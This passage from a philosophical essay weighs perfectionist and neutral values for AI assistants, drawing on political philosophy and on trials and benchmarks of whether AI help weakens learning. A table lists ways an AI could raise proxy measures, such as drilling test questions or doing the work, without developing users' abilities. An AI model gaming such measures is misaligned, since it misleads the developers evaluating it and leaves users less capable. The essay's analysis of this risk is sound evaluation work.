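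Both documents would have the model give Ben his essay and would rule out the dull draft. They differ on what a model may do with its guess about his reflective wishes. Anthropic uses those wishes as the test of healthy reliance, while OpenAI stresses that a guess about them isn't a decision. Both companies appeal to what Ben would want after thinking it over, which is much closer to informed preferences than to perfectionism. If he thought it over and was still happy never to write another paragraph, neither company would give its model a reason to treat that as a problem.

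### The limit in the clause

A perfectionist developer could accept a similar limit and keep a little more of the original aim:

> Help each person develop and use their valuable capacities, and enjoy goods such as knowledge, friendship and freedom from pain, to a high degree. When neither of two worthwhile options is better, explain how they differ and leave the choice to the person. When help is scarce, give everyone a fair share, with priority to people below a decent level, even if others could achieve more. Never wrong anyone to achieve these aims, let people stop when they have had enough, and accept correction even if you expect it to reduce excellence. Offer to teach, but don't withhold help or make it worse to get people to improve unless they have asked you to, and never influence them in ways you would need to hide.

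This limit gives up much of what perfectionists wanted. Their main complaint about assistants that satisfy preferences was that people get quick answers and become no more able than before. An AI under the new sentence will also give Ben the answer whenever he asks for it. It can offer to help him become more able, but he can ignore the offer. A perfectionist can accept this if she thinks that a capacity developed through pressure or trickery is worth less, or that no company should be trusted to apply the pressure. If she thinks neither, she will see the limit as simply a loss of human excellence.

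The sentence also assumes an adult who can ask. A ten-year-old who wants her homework done hasn't authorised anyone to refuse her, and her parents and teachers would have to give that permission for her. Ruth can't authorise anything in words. Her carers might tell an AI to pause before playing the next song, so that she has a chance to reach for the button herself. This withholds help to develop a capacity, and it seems kind as long as they stop if it distresses her.

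Most adults will never write instructions like Ben's or choose between a concierge and a coach, so the company's default settings will determine how often their assistant offers a lesson and how hard it is to turn the offers off.

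## Settling whose idea of the good life is used

Someone at the company has to choose those default settings, and the choice depends on what that person thinks is worth developing. Miriam, for example, belongs to a small religious community and keeps its accounts. She thinks that a good life consists of prayer, obedience and care for her family, and that pride in being clever is a temptation. She asks an assistant how she might use a year when she will have more free time, and it lists a statistics degree first. It gives its reasons openly and drops the subject when she isn't interested. The assistant has followed the whole clause, but she may still wonder who decided that statistics was a better use of the year than prayer.

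Many political philosophers defend *neutrality*, the principle that governments should not act on disputed ideas of the good life. If the principle also applies to AI companies, a perfectionist target may be illegitimate even if its idea of the good life is correct.

### Versions of neutrality

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes several versions, all of them written for states:

- *Consent*: the state should not promote the good unless the people under its authority agree to this.
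- *Consensus*: the state should not aim to promote the good unless there is a consensus in society for doing so.
- *Public justification*: the state should not justify what it does by appealing to ideas of the good about which reasonable people disagree.
- *Means and ends*: the state should meet the public justification standard, and it should also not favour some permissible ideas of the good as a way of reaching a neutral goal.

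A company can easily meet the consent version on paper, because every user accepts its terms of service. But Miriam probably didn't think that agreeing to use an assistant meant agreeing to its views on prayer. The consensus version would let a state promote a religion that nearly everyone belonged to, which doesn't look neutral. It also depends on what officials intend, and outsiders often can't tell.

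The public justification version avoids this problem by looking at the reasons officials give, but neutral reasons are easy to supply. The company could say that a degree would raise Miriam's income, and that money is useful for almost any plan of life. A government could justify promoting one religion by saying that this keeps the peace. The philosophers Alan Patten and Matthew Kramer therefore think that a neutral justification isn't enough, and the means and ends version is a response to their criticism.

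Perfectionists reject all four arguments for neutrality. Joseph Raz thinks strict neutrality would endanger much of the culture that people cherish, because valuable ways of life need political support. Others argue that neutralists overvalue agreement, or that a state can be stable and avoid abusing its power without being neutral.

### The argument from respect

Mang, in *Perfectionism, Political Justification, and Confucianism*, sets out the usual argument against perfectionist policies:

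1. Reasonable people can disagree about the good life.
2. When the state justifies its use of power, it must give each citizen due respect.
3. It therefore may not appeal to any conception of the good life in that justification, at least on constitutional essentials and basic matters of justice.
4. Perfectionist policies inevitably appeal to some conception of the good life.
5. So the state may not adopt them, at least on those matters.

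Rawls supports the first premise with what he calls the burdens of judgement, the ordinary obstacles that lead careful people to different conclusions. The evidence is complex, and people weigh the same considerations differently, partly because their experiences of life differ. So Miriam and a statistician could both think hard about how to live and never agree.

Getting from disagreement to neutrality is harder. Charles Larmore argues that respecting persons means engaging their capacity to think and act for reasons, so political principles should be as justifiable to Miriam as they are to the people who impose them. He thinks this is possible only if everyone sets aside disputed views about the good and argues from common ground.

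Perfectionists reply that respecting a person is different from respecting her views. Miriam can change her mind in response to evidence and argument, so if a degree would be better for her, someone who gives her sound reasons for thinking so is treating her as a rational person. Martha Nussbaum answers that people's doctrines are a deep part of their search for meaning, so a government that denigrates those doctrines suggests that the people who hold them are worth less than other citizens.

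Nussbaum's answer works best for commitments that are part of someone's identity. Miriam's faith is one, but Tom's opinion that history is a waste of time probably isn't, so it gives an AI no reason to keep quiet about the evening class. Nussbaum also needs to decide how reasonable a view must be to get this protection. If the view must survive new information and critical reflection, many people's views won't qualify. If it only has to come from an effort to find meaning in life, astrology qualifies too. The encyclopedia points out that the weaker standard supports very wide neutrality but has little to do with people's capacity to respond to reasons.

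The distinction between respecting people and respecting their views seems sound, but it is less reassuring when an AI gives the reasons. Miriam may run out of objections only because the AI argues better than she does.

### Self-respect and independence

Rawls thought self-respect requires a secure conviction that one's plan of life is worth carrying out and confidence that one can carry it out. A state that singles out some pursuits as especially valuable may weaken that conviction in people who have chosen others.

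Perfectionists have two answers. Kramer argues that people's self-respect can also depend on the excellence their society achieves, so promoting excellence may strengthen it. Steven Wall argues that what matters is *merited* self-respect, which comes from living a worthwhile life and not merely from believing that one does.

Kramer's answer suits an opera house better than an AI assistant. Miriam might take some pride in her country's scientists, but that won't help her much if the assistant keeps ranking her plans below theirs. Wall's answer gives an AI a good reason not to flatter people about their plans, but it requires the company to know whose self-respect is merited.

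Ronald Dworkin claimed that people have a right to *ethical independence*. He accepted that we can't escape the influence of other people's ideas about how to live, but he thought this influence should arise "organically" from the decisions of millions of free people, not be imposed by political majorities. Jonathan Quong bases a similar objection on equal status. In his view, a state that encourages some pursuits because they are better presumes that some citizens are not fully capable of forming and revising an idea of the good. He thinks this insults them even if it doesn't change what they do.

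Perfectionists can accept that people have rights over the important decisions in their lives but deny that people have a general right against every effort to promote the good. They can also say that presuming someone makes mistakes is not an insult, since a state that enforces a disputed law about justice always presumes that the law's opponents are wrong.

This answers Quong well enough when the assistant makes one suggestion, because a friend who recommended statistics wouldn't be denying that Miriam was her equal. Dworkin's argument is harder to answer in the case of AI. If millions of people ask the same few assistants how to live, and the assistants all favour the same pursuits, those people's decisions are no longer very independent of one another, even though no majority has imposed anything.

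### Disagreement about justice

People disagree about justice as well as flourishing. McDevitt (2016), in *An Argument For Anti-Perfectionism*, says that any defender of neutrality must therefore answer the *asymmetry objection* by explaining why a state may act on judgements about justice but not about flourishing.

Brian Barry defended neutrality on the grounds that we can't be certain any conception of the good is true. McDevitt replies that the same doubts apply to judgements about justice. Quong's defence relies on an idealised picture of citizens, which McDevitt thinks nobody can justify. McDevitt proposes looking instead at what people *could* agree on. They could agree on justice as a set of constraints, McDevitt argues, but not on judgements about the good, because those depend on metaphysical commitments that people will never share.

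That is plausible for Miriam's belief that prayer brings her closer to God, but much less so for the belief that friendship makes a life better, which people accept whatever they think about God.

If the objection is right, a developer can't consistently delete the clause's first sentence, about developing capacities, because people dispute it, and keep the third, which gives priority to people below a decent level. People dispute the third sentence too. Ana might think that tutoring should go to whoever will make the most of it, and plenty of reasonable people would agree with her.

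The company does have a practical reason to treat them differently. It has to divide the tutoring by some rule, however much people disagree, whereas it can usually let Miriam decide what to do with her year. But this reason has limits, because if the company gives her a list of suggestions, it still has to choose which one to put first.

### Neutrality that perfectionists can accept

Wall, who wrote the encyclopedia's entry on perfectionism, has proposed a restricted principle of neutrality. It applies when several ideals of the good are open to the people in a society, each has adherents there, and there is no rational basis for ranking any of them above the others. A state that promotes the good must then support them even-handedly, but it may still favour them over worthless ideals.

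The clause's second sentence already requires something like this within one person's life, since it lets Daniel choose between the orchestra and his friends. Wall's principle extends the idea to groups. If reason can't rank a religious life against an ambitious career, a company would violate the principle by training its assistant carefully on career advice and leaving it ignorant about religious life.

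Somebody still has to judge whether reason can rank the ideals. Miriam thinks prayer is better, and an engineer at the company may think it is a waste of time. If the engineer is in charge, restricted neutrality won't protect her, because he will conclude that the principle doesn't apply. Wall also wrote the principle for a single society. An assistant used worldwide has users with almost every ideal, so its makers would have to be even-handed between far more of them.

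Mang defends *moderate perfectionism*, which lets the state rely on separate judgements about the good life if they are sound, widely shared and not very controversial. For example, the state could rely on the judgements that close relationships, aesthetic experience and courage contribute to a good life, and that addiction to hard drugs is seriously harmful. Citizens can accept these judgements without sharing a complete theory of the good, and can use them to justify laws to one another without hostility. Wall replies that someone with a complete theory can care about civility too. Mang accepts this for the sake of argument, but doesn't expect citizens to agree on any such theory.

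Collis Tahzib, who supports much of this approach, objects that reasonable people could reject any of these judgements, and that confirming they all accept them would be daunting. This matters if respect requires reasons that nobody can reasonably reject, though a company choosing its default settings could perhaps meet a lower standard. Miriam would probably accept friendship, courage and understanding as goods, but these judgements are too general to give the assistant a reason to put statistics above prayer. Moderate perfectionism avoids offending her mainly by leaving out the comparisons on which she and the company disagree.

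### Whether a company is like a government

An AI company can't fine or imprison Miriam for ignoring its advice, but most neutralists also object to gentler measures, such as subsidies for the arts. Taxpayers have to pay for those subsidies, though, whereas Miriam can cancel her subscription. Few people think a religious publisher or a mathematics magazine has to be neutral about the good life.

But few publishers reach as many people as AI systems do. Laukkonen and colleagues report that more than a billion people use standalone AI systems every month. In *Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment*, Schuster and Kilov (2025) use self-driving cars to explain why scale matters. Human drivers react to an unavoidable accident in different ways, so who gets hurt is partly luck. If every self-driving car protected its passengers at the expense of pedestrians, the risk would always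 fall on the same group. They conclude that AI operating on a scale that amounts to governance must satisfy the norms we apply to governments.

Advice could become uniform in the same way if one designer's weights pushed everyone in Daniel's position towards the orchestra. Still, most of Schuster and Kilov's examples, such as criminal sentencing and the allocation of medical resources, are decisions that people can't refuse. Miriam can ignore advice, so it is less like governance.

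Rawls meant his principles of justice for the "basic structure" of society, the main institutions that determine people's liberties and opportunities. *Reconstructing AI Ethics Principles* explains that philosophers disagree about whether this includes only institutions with legal power to coerce, or also private companies with profound enough effects. In an essay for the American Academy of Arts and Sciences, Gabriel argues that when companies or governments use AI in settings where norms of equal justice apply, it must meet a standard of public justification, support citizens' rights, and produce fair outcomes, especially for the worst off.

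AI companies also have more reason than democratic governments to be neutral. Voters can remove a government that spends too much on statistics courses, but Miriam has no vote on an assistant's default settings. Tasioulas (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence, Humanistic Ethics*, complains that corporate, bureaucratic and political elites choose the values in AI with little democratic control, and that a few technology companies account for most of the investment. Laukkonen and colleagues say that a handful of scientists largely determine the character and values of leading models.

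How neutral a company should be therefore seems to depend on the alternatives. If Miriam can choose among many assistants with different outlooks, the company's position is close to a magazine's. If only one assistant works well in her language, or her children's school requires it, the company has much of the power of a public authority without being elected. The number of brands is a poor measure of how much choice she has, since several may use the same underlying model. Requiring every company to be neutral would also be a mistake, because nobody could then build an assistant specially for a community like hers.

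### Fair principles and true ones

Gabriel argued in 2020 that developers should look for principles that people with different beliefs can accept as fair, rather than try to find the true moral theory and build it into AI. No existing theory is likely to contain the whole truth. Even if one did, its supporters couldn't convince everyone by evidence and reason alone, so building it into a powerful technology would impose their values on other people and could become a form of domination. He suggested three ways to find fair principles.

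One is to look for an *overlapping consensus*, in which people support the same principles for different reasons. Human rights are his main candidate. Rights against violence have wide support, but they leave many questions open. Rights to goods such as education would give an AI more guidance, but fewer people agree on them. A right to develop one's capacities to a high degree would presumably have even less support.

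Existing codes of AI ethics aren't much help to perfectionists either. A survey of 84 documents found that they were converging on transparency, fairness, avoiding harm, responsibility and privacy, none of which is a form of excellence. Some codes mention human flourishing, but the philosopher Brent Mittelstadt criticised such terms as too vague to guide action. Private industry wrote the largest share of the surveyed documents, and Africa, Central Asia, and South and Central America were underrepresented.

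Another way is Rawls's *veil of ignorance*, behind which people choose principles without knowing their own moral beliefs or their place in society. Gabriel expects them to choose safe AI and opportunities for human control, and perhaps priority for the worst off. *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems* (Weidinger, McKee and colleagues, 2023) tested part of this in five studies with 2,508 participants. People who didn't know what position they would occupy chose principles that favoured the worst off more often than people who knew it, and were more likely to endorse their choice on reflection. Greater concern for fairness, rather than politics or attitudes to risk, explained the difference.

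This supports the priority the clause gives to people like Ben but provides little evidence about perfectionism. Researchers can hide a participant's position from her, but they can't make her forget whether she believes in God. Someone who really didn't know whether she would be Miriam or Ana would probably reject any target based on one woman's ideal, unless she could switch it off.

People could also combine their views directly. Adding up preferences works badly because individuals are often inconsistent and because every method of combining rankings breaks some reasonable requirement, as Kenneth Arrow and others proved. Gabriel sees more promise in discussion and voting, which can give principles legitimacy as well as a good justification.

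Schuster and Kilov argue that training an AI on people's feedback doesn't confer the same legitimacy as a vote. Suppose the public disagrees about whether past drug abuse should affect a patient's place on an organ waiting list. After a public debate and a referendum, even the losing side has a political reason to accept the result. If a developer instead trained an AI on many people's judgements about individual patients, nobody would have debated the policy it learned, and nobody would know how their own answers had affected that policy.

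The feedback also doesn't show which view is correct. Condorcet's jury theorem is the usual argument for trusting a majority, but it supports the majority only when each person is more likely to be right than wrong. If three people judge independently and each is right 60% of the time, their majority is right 64.8% of the time, and with 101 people this rises to about 98%. If each is right only 40% of the time, a majority of the 101 is right about 2% of the time. So if most raters overvalue careers and underrate a contemplative life, hiring more raters will make the AI more likely to be wrong about Miriam.

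In *A Matter of Principle* (2025), Gabriel and Keeling develop the case for fair processes. They criticise two common targets, following people's intentions and being "helpful, honest and harmless", for giving an AI too little guidance when it works in many areas and affects several parties at once. They also think these targets are usually given the wrong kind of justification, one that neglects the need to justify an AI's actions to the people they affect. Principles produced by fair processes would meet this need and could differ between contexts.

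Their view doesn't exclude perfectionism. If a fair process produced a perfectionist target for an AI tutor in public schools, the tutor could follow it. But the target's authority would come from the process, so the public could later replace the target even if perfectionism were true.

Gabriel also wants the process to allow for widespread moral error, since people in the past accepted serious injustices. This is awkward for him, because recognising that nearly everyone is wrong requires a standard other than what they currently accept. He could reply that if people can keep revising the process, they have a chance to discover their mistakes without anyone setting the standard in advance.

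### Tasioulas on ethical truth

Tasioulas, who also co-wrote the Aristotelian proposal for AI as an intelligent tool, doubts that anyone can set ethical truth aside in this way. Rawls held that truths about which reasonable people disagree can't be premises in arguments about political justice. Tasioulas replies, briefly, that reasonable disagreement and the respect it calls for are themselves ethical subjects, so anyone who says that disagreement requires neutrality has already taken an ethical position.

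This is a good reply to someone who claims to have no ethical commitments, but Gabriel and Rawls don't claim that. They can say that respect for persons really is required and still decline to say whether Miriam should pray or study. Tasioulas would need a further argument to show that a position on respect commits them to a position on Miriam's choice.

He calls his alternative a humanistic ethics. He recognises several goods, including achievement, understanding, friendship and play, and doesn't assume there is always one best way to combine them. He also values procedures for more than their results. For example, he thinks sentencing by a robot judge would sacrifice an ideal of reciprocity between citizens, even if its sentences were less biased than a human judge's.

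He also makes participation part of the good. A government could make everyone happy by putting a drug in the water supply, but people would be passive, and he thinks well-being consists mainly in engaging successfully with worthwhile pursuits. He similarly values taking part in democratic decisions because it affirms people's standing as free and equal members of the community. So although he believes in objective goods, he doesn't want experts to impose them.

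Gabriel and Tasioulas would therefore both want citizens to help choose an assistant's values, but they would probably run the discussion differently. Gabriel would look for rules that Miriam and an atheist could both accept, while Tasioulas would not object if they argued about whether prayer is worthwhile. That argument might teach them something, and perfectionists should welcome it. But if the citizens then had to vote, Miriam would be safer under Gabriel's approach because her community is small.

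### Three ways to set the values

China's rules let a central authority decide. According to Laukkonen and colleagues, Chinese law requires generative AI and recommendation systems to align with core socialist values, which the Communist Party sets. Researchers have built tests and collections of rules to help developers comply. The source of the values is at least public, which isn't always true of a company's default settings. But if the party is mistaken about the good life, that mistake can spread to every system the law covers.

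The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein proposes a liberal approach, in which AI in liberal democracies should preserve people's dignity and freedom of choice. It should help them overcome bias and a lack of information without adopting one conception of the good. Governments may still write specifications for some public uses, as long as they are open about their aims, remain accountable, and give users a real choice.

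An assistant of this kind would tell Miriam what a degree costs and what graduates go on to do, then leave the rest to her. But someone has to decide what counts as a bias, just as they would when predicting what Ben would want on reflection. Miriam would describe her reluctance to leave the community as loyalty, while a secular designer might see it as a fear of change that the assistant should help her overcome.

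Laukkonen and colleagues want a polycentric system, in which many organisations share oversight of AI. A developer would supply a model that is easy to steer, and other groups would add their own values in a layer of "middleware". A parent might buy a homeschooling package from an educational charity, and an online community might elect a council to set rules for the AI agents in its forums. Miriam's community could write a layer that treats prayer as a worthwhile way to spend a year.

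Some parts of this already exist on a small scale. One research group connected a general model to a collection of small models, each representing a community or outlook, and showed that developers could add new ones without retraining the general model. In another project, a representative sample of 1,000 people helped write a constitution for an Anthropic model, which showed less social bias and did equally well on benchmarks. OpenAI surveyed more than a thousand people around the world and changed parts of its Model Spec where their views differed from its policies. But the company kept the final say and rejected some of their proposals as too risky. Laukkonen and colleagues would like future exercises to ask people which capacities AI should cultivate in its users.

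Their claim that any centralised attempt to define the good life "inevitably collapses into paternalism or authoritarianism" is too strong. Many countries set a national curriculum, which says centrally what children ought to learn, and remain democracies. The example also suggests that central decisions are tolerable when, like a curriculum, they are public, can be changed by voters, and apply only during limited hours such as the school day.

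The polycentric approach isn't neutral either. Laukkonen and colleagues want it to rest on values that at least leave room for liberty and pluralism, and admit that some cultures reject these. They also rely on people's freedom to leave a group whose values they dislike. This works well for members of an online forum, but Miriam's fifteen-year-old daughter can't easily leave her family. If the elders choose the middleware for every household, a local authority replaces the distant one over her, and it may be stricter.

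### Whether a target that users write is still perfectionist

If people write their own targets, as Laukkonen and colleagues want, the result may not be perfectionist. Suppose Tom writes "give me the football results and never suggest anything else". A developer who counts the assistant as a complete success because it obeys Tom has gone back to satisfying preferences.

A perfectionist could support the same product for other reasons. If directing one's own life is itself a good, as Mill and Raz believed, Tom exercises his capacity to do so by writing the instruction, even if he develops no other capacity. The developer could also limit what users may write to worthwhile aims, so that Ana couldn't ask for help in becoming a better liar. Or the developer could believe that companies are so bad at promoting excellence that there will be more of it if they don't try. According to the encyclopedia,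 a view can count as perfectionist even if it always pursues its ends indirectly, though a version that always advised people to reject perfectionism might not deserve the name.

A developer who cares only about preferences has no reason to regret that Tom will never find out whether he likes history. A perfectionist may think Tom is missing something and still believe that a company shouldn't try to correct it. It is consistent to accept perfectionism about what makes a life good and reject it as a guide to using power.

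A developer who took this position could add a sixth sentence to the clause:

> Take each person's own idea of a good life as your guide to what is valuable, within limits set by a fair and public process. If they have not given you one, rely on goods that people with different ideals widely accept.

Miriam can now tell the assistant what matters to her, and it will help her plan a year of prayer as carefully as it would a degree. It will also stop putting statistics first, so she may only ever use her talent for figures on the community's accounts. Ruth can't give an AI an idea of the good life, but the widely accepted goods include friendship and freedom from pain, which suit her well.

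No fair and public process yet exists for a product with users in almost every country, so for now the company would have to set the limits itself. The sentence also doesn't settle what should happen when two people's ideas conflict. If Miriam's daughter asks the family's assistant how to apply for a degree in statistics, the assistant has to decide whether "each person" means the daughter, who is asking, or Miriam, who set it up.

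## Testing whether an AI develops people's abilities

The company that built Ben's tutor wants to know whether the clause works. After a year with the tutor, Ben gets nearly every fraction problem right, rates the tutor highly, and answers its questions most evenings, but he might still be unable to add a half and a third without his phone.

The company could measure four different things:

- how well Ben does with the tutor's help;
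- how well he does after the company takes the tutor away;
- how the tutor behaves in conversation;
- how his life goes over the following years.

All four are measurable proxies for what the company cares about. A proxy can become much less informative once an AI learns to raise it.

| Measure | How an AI could raise it without developing Ben's abilities |
|---|---|
| Performance with the AI | Do the fractions for him |
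| Performance without the AI | Drill him on the few kinds of question in the test |
| Conduct in conversation | Ask guiding questions whether or not he needs them |
| How his life goes | Teach him to expect less, so that he reports being more satisfied |

How well people perform with the AI is the easiest result to measure and probably the most misleading. In a trial that Bastani and colleagues published in 2025, about 1,000 high-school students practised mathematics either with GPT-4 or without it. According to *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026), the students who had GPT-4 did 48% better than the others during practice but 17% worse in a later exam taken without it.

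Testing people without the AI is better, but it isn't always the right standard. We would let Ben wear his glasses for a reading test, and if he will always have help with tax forms, it may not matter whether he can fill one in alone. A perfectionist needs a reason to want people to have a particular ability without help. The reason may be that other abilities depend on it, as algebra depends on fractions, or that using it is part of a good life.

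A developer can easily measure the tutor's conduct by simulating thousands of conversations before releasing a model, but this gives only indirect evidence about Ben. How his life goes is closest to what perfectionists care about. Researchers already study flourishing over time in several countries, and according to Laukkonen and colleagues, these researchers have found some universal patterns, such as the importance of social connection, and trade-offs that depend on context. But so much affects a life over five years that the effect of one assistant would be hard to detect, and the company would have replaced the model long before the results came in.

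### Ability after the AI has gone

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three randomised experiments with 1,222 people in the United States. In the first, 354 people worked through 15 fraction problems. About half of them had GPT-5 in a sidebar for the first 12, and the researchers removed it for the last three. GPT-5 already had each problem and its solution, so people could get the answer by typing "answer?". Pay didn't depend on getting answers right and anyone could skip a problem, so the researchers treated skipping as a sign that someone had stopped trying.

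On the last three problems, the AI group solved 57% and the comparison group solved 74%. The AI group also skipped more of them, 20% compared with 11%.

These figures may greatly exaggerate the effect. The researchers excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, to limit the sample to people who could do basic fractions. But people in the AI group who couldn't do fractions could copy the answers and stay in the sample, while those in the comparison group failed and were removed. The exclusions, which also covered people who failed an attention check, removed 43 of 163 people from the comparison group but only six of 191 from the AI group. If none of the excluded people could have solved any of the last three problems, putting them back would give the AI group 55% and the comparison group 54%, and the effect would be gone. That is an extreme assumption, but it means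 the first experiment can't establish much by itself.

Liu and colleagues recognised the problem and ran an improved version with 667 people. They decided whom to exclude using a short pretest that everyone took without AI, so they lost similar shares of the two groups (12% and 13%). They also gave the comparison group a sidebar of worked examples and removed it at the same point as the AI, in case losing a sidebar was distracting. This time the AI group solved 71% of the final problems and the comparison group 77%. The AI group skipped 10% and the comparison group 7%, a difference that was not statistically significant. With the better design, the effect on performance was about a third of its original size, and the evidence that people had become less persistent was now weak.

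A third experiment gave 201 people reading questions from SAT practice material and found larger effects. The AI group solved 76% of the final questions and skipped 8%, while the comparison group solved 89% and skipped 1%.

In the improved fractions experiment, the researchers also asked people how they had used the AI. The 61% who had mainly wanted answers solved 65% of the final problems. The 27% who had wanted hints or clarifications solved 76%, almost the same as the comparison group. The remaining 12% said they hadn't used the AI at all, and they solved 89%, far more than people who never had it. People chose for themselves how to use the AI, so these results don't show that answers do harm and hints don't. Those who didn't use it were probably more able or more determined to begin with, and the same may be true of those who asked for hints. The groups didn't differ significantly on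 the pretest, but it had only three easy problems and could have missed real differences.

Liu and colleagues suggest that getting answers in seconds makes unaided work feel slow, and that people who never struggle don't find out what they can do. Another possible explanation is that the comparison group had just practised fractions by hand and many people in the AI group hadn't. Ben would still have a problem in that case, but he could fix it with ordinary practice. The test came immediately after sessions of about 15 minutes, so nobody knows whether the difference would have lasted until the next day.

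Wu, Belem and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, tried to change how much people used AI by deducting points each time they used it. The 124 participants worked on puzzles in which they used five clues to put six objects in order. They worked alone first, then for 20 minutes during which two of the three groups could ask a simulated AI for help, and then alone again. Each solved puzzle earned one point. Each request for help revealed where one object belonged, and participants lost 0.1 points per request in one group and 0.18 in the other.

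All three groups improved. The number of objects they placed correctly per minute rose by 1.95 with no helper, 1.66 with the expensive helper and 1.32 with the cheap one. This order is consistent with easy help slowing learning, but the difference between the cheap helper and no helper was significant only under a lenient statistical test. The groups were also about equally accurate at the end.

The share of time people spent working alone before asking for help predicted their improvement, but the number of requests didn't. Each extra minute of solo work out of the 20 went with about 1.5% higher accuracy in the final phase, though here too, determined people may have both worked alone longer and scored higher. When Wu and colleagues predicted final performance from performance in the middle phase, their predictions were too high for people who had used the helper and too low for people who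 hadn't. That is a good reason not to judge Ben by his scores with the tutor.

### Trials in which people learned more

Other researchers have found that AI helps people learn. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, gave 211 undergraduates up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar topic, such as gene editing, and write an essay about it. They randomly chose which students could use AI. On a test without AI straight afterwards, students who had been allowed to use it scored 7.2 percentage points higher than the others, who averaged 56.3%. A week later they were still 3.9 points ahead, and they wrote better essays unaided. The gains are modest. The immediate test had five questions, so 7.2 points is about a third of one question.

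Most students who used ChatGPT worked with it, mainly by having it explain concepts. About 9% of users had it do the work for them. Their essays got higher marks than the comparison group's on the day, but the advantage was gone a week later, when they worked without AI. As in the comparison of hints and answers, these students chose how to use the AI, so the difference may partly reflect who chose each approach.

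*StudentBench* (Northcutt, Hasmani and colleagues, 2026) tested 2,383 students on new questions in the style of the GRE, an American graduate school admissions exam. Between two tests, students spent an hour with an AI tutor, with a human tutor, or watching unrelated videos. Those with AI tutors gained 6.15 points more than those who watched videos, or one and a half to two extra correct answers out of 27. Overall, AI and human tutors were statistically equivalent, though the study could not establish this for the verbal section alone. The result shows that an hour with an AI tutor is better than an hour of no study, but not that it is better than an hour with a textbook. The final test again came straight after the session.

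*AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (LearnLM Team at Google and Eedi, 2025) reports a smaller trial in which 165 pupils in British secondary schools did at least as well with an AI tutor as with human ones. But a human tutor checked every message before the pupil saw it, and changed about a quarter of them by more than a character or two. *On-Premises Multi-Course RAG Tutoring for Business Education* (2026) describes a carefully designed AI tutor that produced larger immediate gains than active-learning classes in undergraduate physics. It also notes that Bastani and colleagues tried a second version of their assistant, with safeguards based on teachers' advice. Those safeguards reduced the harm to exam results, but this doesn't show that students learned more than they would have without AI.

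These findings conflict less than they seem to. In the fractions experiments, getting the answer from the AI replaced the whole exercise, while the comparison group practised. Contractor and Reyes tested knowledge of a topic, which an AI can explain, and gave everyone the same time to study. Outside a laboratory, students can stop early. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* examined millions of interactions on a commercial learning platform after ChatGPT's release, and found that students spent less time on mathematics problems and learned less from them. This wasn't an experiment, but it suggests that a tutor could teach Ben well while he studies and still leave him knowing less about fractions, because he spends less time on them.

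The effect may also depend on what someone already knows. Contractor and Reyes mention a study in which an AI drafting assistant improved the later unaided work of senior patent lawyers but not of junior ones. If tutoring is similar, the average across all users could rise because Ana is learning faster, even though Ben is learning nothing.

### What three benchmarks count as good

Trials take months, so developers also use benchmarks, which score how an AI behaves. *HumanAgencyBench* (Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues, 2025) tests whether assistants support human agency, which it defines as the capacity to deliberately shape one's future through action. It covers six behaviours: asking clarifying questions, not manipulating the user's values, correcting misinformation, leaving important decisions to the user, encouraging learning, and maintaining social boundaries.

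For each behaviour, a language model wrote 3,000 messages from imaginary users, and the researchers chose 500 varied ones. Another model marks the assistant's reply to each message out of ten, deducting points for faults. On encouraging learning, for example, a reply loses seven points for giving a complete answer and four for lacking guiding questions. Across 25 models, average scores ranged from 24.2% for asking clarifying questions to 42.1% for not manipulating values, with encouraging learning at 33.5%.

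The learning tests fit the clause fairly well, because the imaginary users ask for guidance and say they don't want the answer. Most assistants explained the steps and then gave the answer anyway. But the tests on values aren't perfectionist. In these, a user cares more about something odd, such as palindromes, than about money, and the assistant scores well by helping him act on that. It would presumably also score well by helping Rawls's man count his blades of grass. HumanAgencyBench therefore treats agency as good, whatever people choose to do with it. Assistants also lose points for making an important decision for a user, even one who begs them to. That rule makes sense for Daniel, whose two lives can't be ranked, but it could penalise useful advice to someone about to make an obvious mistake. Sturgeon and colleagues warn developers not to use the scores as targets.

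*Measuring AI Alignment with Human Flourishing* (Hilliard, Jagadeesh and colleagues, 2025) describes the Flourishing AI Benchmark, which uses a wider idea of the good. It scores models on character, relationships, happiness, meaning, health, finances and faith, using 1,229 questions. More than three quarters of the questions have a correct answer, and many of these come from existing exams. A model's health score therefore depends partly on knowledge of anatomy, and its meaning score partly on knowledge of academic philosophy. A language model playing an expert grades the advice that models give on the remaining questions.

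To get the overall score, the researchers multiply the seven scores and take the seventh root. This rewards balance, much as multiplying Daniel's scores for music and friendship did. OpenAI's o3 came first among 28 models with 72, well below the researchers' target of 90. It scored only 43 on faith, and a 90 there would have raised its overall score to about 80.

Most of the categories come from Tyler VanderWeele, who directs Harvard's Human Flourishing Program. He chose his main ones because nearly everyone wants them and people value them for their own sake. He left out faith because he regarded religious community as a path to flourishing, not a part of it. Hilliard and colleagues added it, partly because research had associated active church membership with flourishing. Miriam would probably welcome the addition, but many secular users would not. Knowledge and achievement, which matter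 most to Hurka, are not categories. Much of the benchmark also measures the model's own knowledge, so a developer could raise the score by training the model on anatomy without making Ben better at anything.

*Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues, 2026) combines 26 benchmarks, including adapted versions of the other two, into 809 criteria. Of these, 460 describe desirable behaviour, such as guiding a student's reasoning, and 349 describe harmful behaviour, such as doing the student's work. Each criterion has three scenarios, each with a teenage and an adult version, and the researchers ran them all on ten models, producing 48,540 conversations. In each, a language model played the user for up to six turns and pressed the AI to fail, and another model judged whether the behaviour had occurred.

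The AI systems showed the desirable behaviour in 68.7% of evaluations and avoided the harmful behaviour in 53.1%. They did worst on learning and skill development, where the figures were 45.9% and 16.3%. These figures don't estimate behaviour in ordinary use, since most users don't try to make an assistant fail.

One case that ImpactBench counts as a failure closely resembles that of Ben's essay. A simulated student with a deadline asked Claude Sonnet 5 for a thesis and an outline. The model began by asking for the student's own ideas, but under pressure it wrote the whole essay. Under the clause, the assistant should write Ben's essay if he still wants it after a question or two, so an AI that followed the clause perfectly would lose marks here. This criterion rests on the view that only capacities count. Other criteria reward an AI for leaving decisions to the user, so the total score combines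 conflicting ideas of the good.

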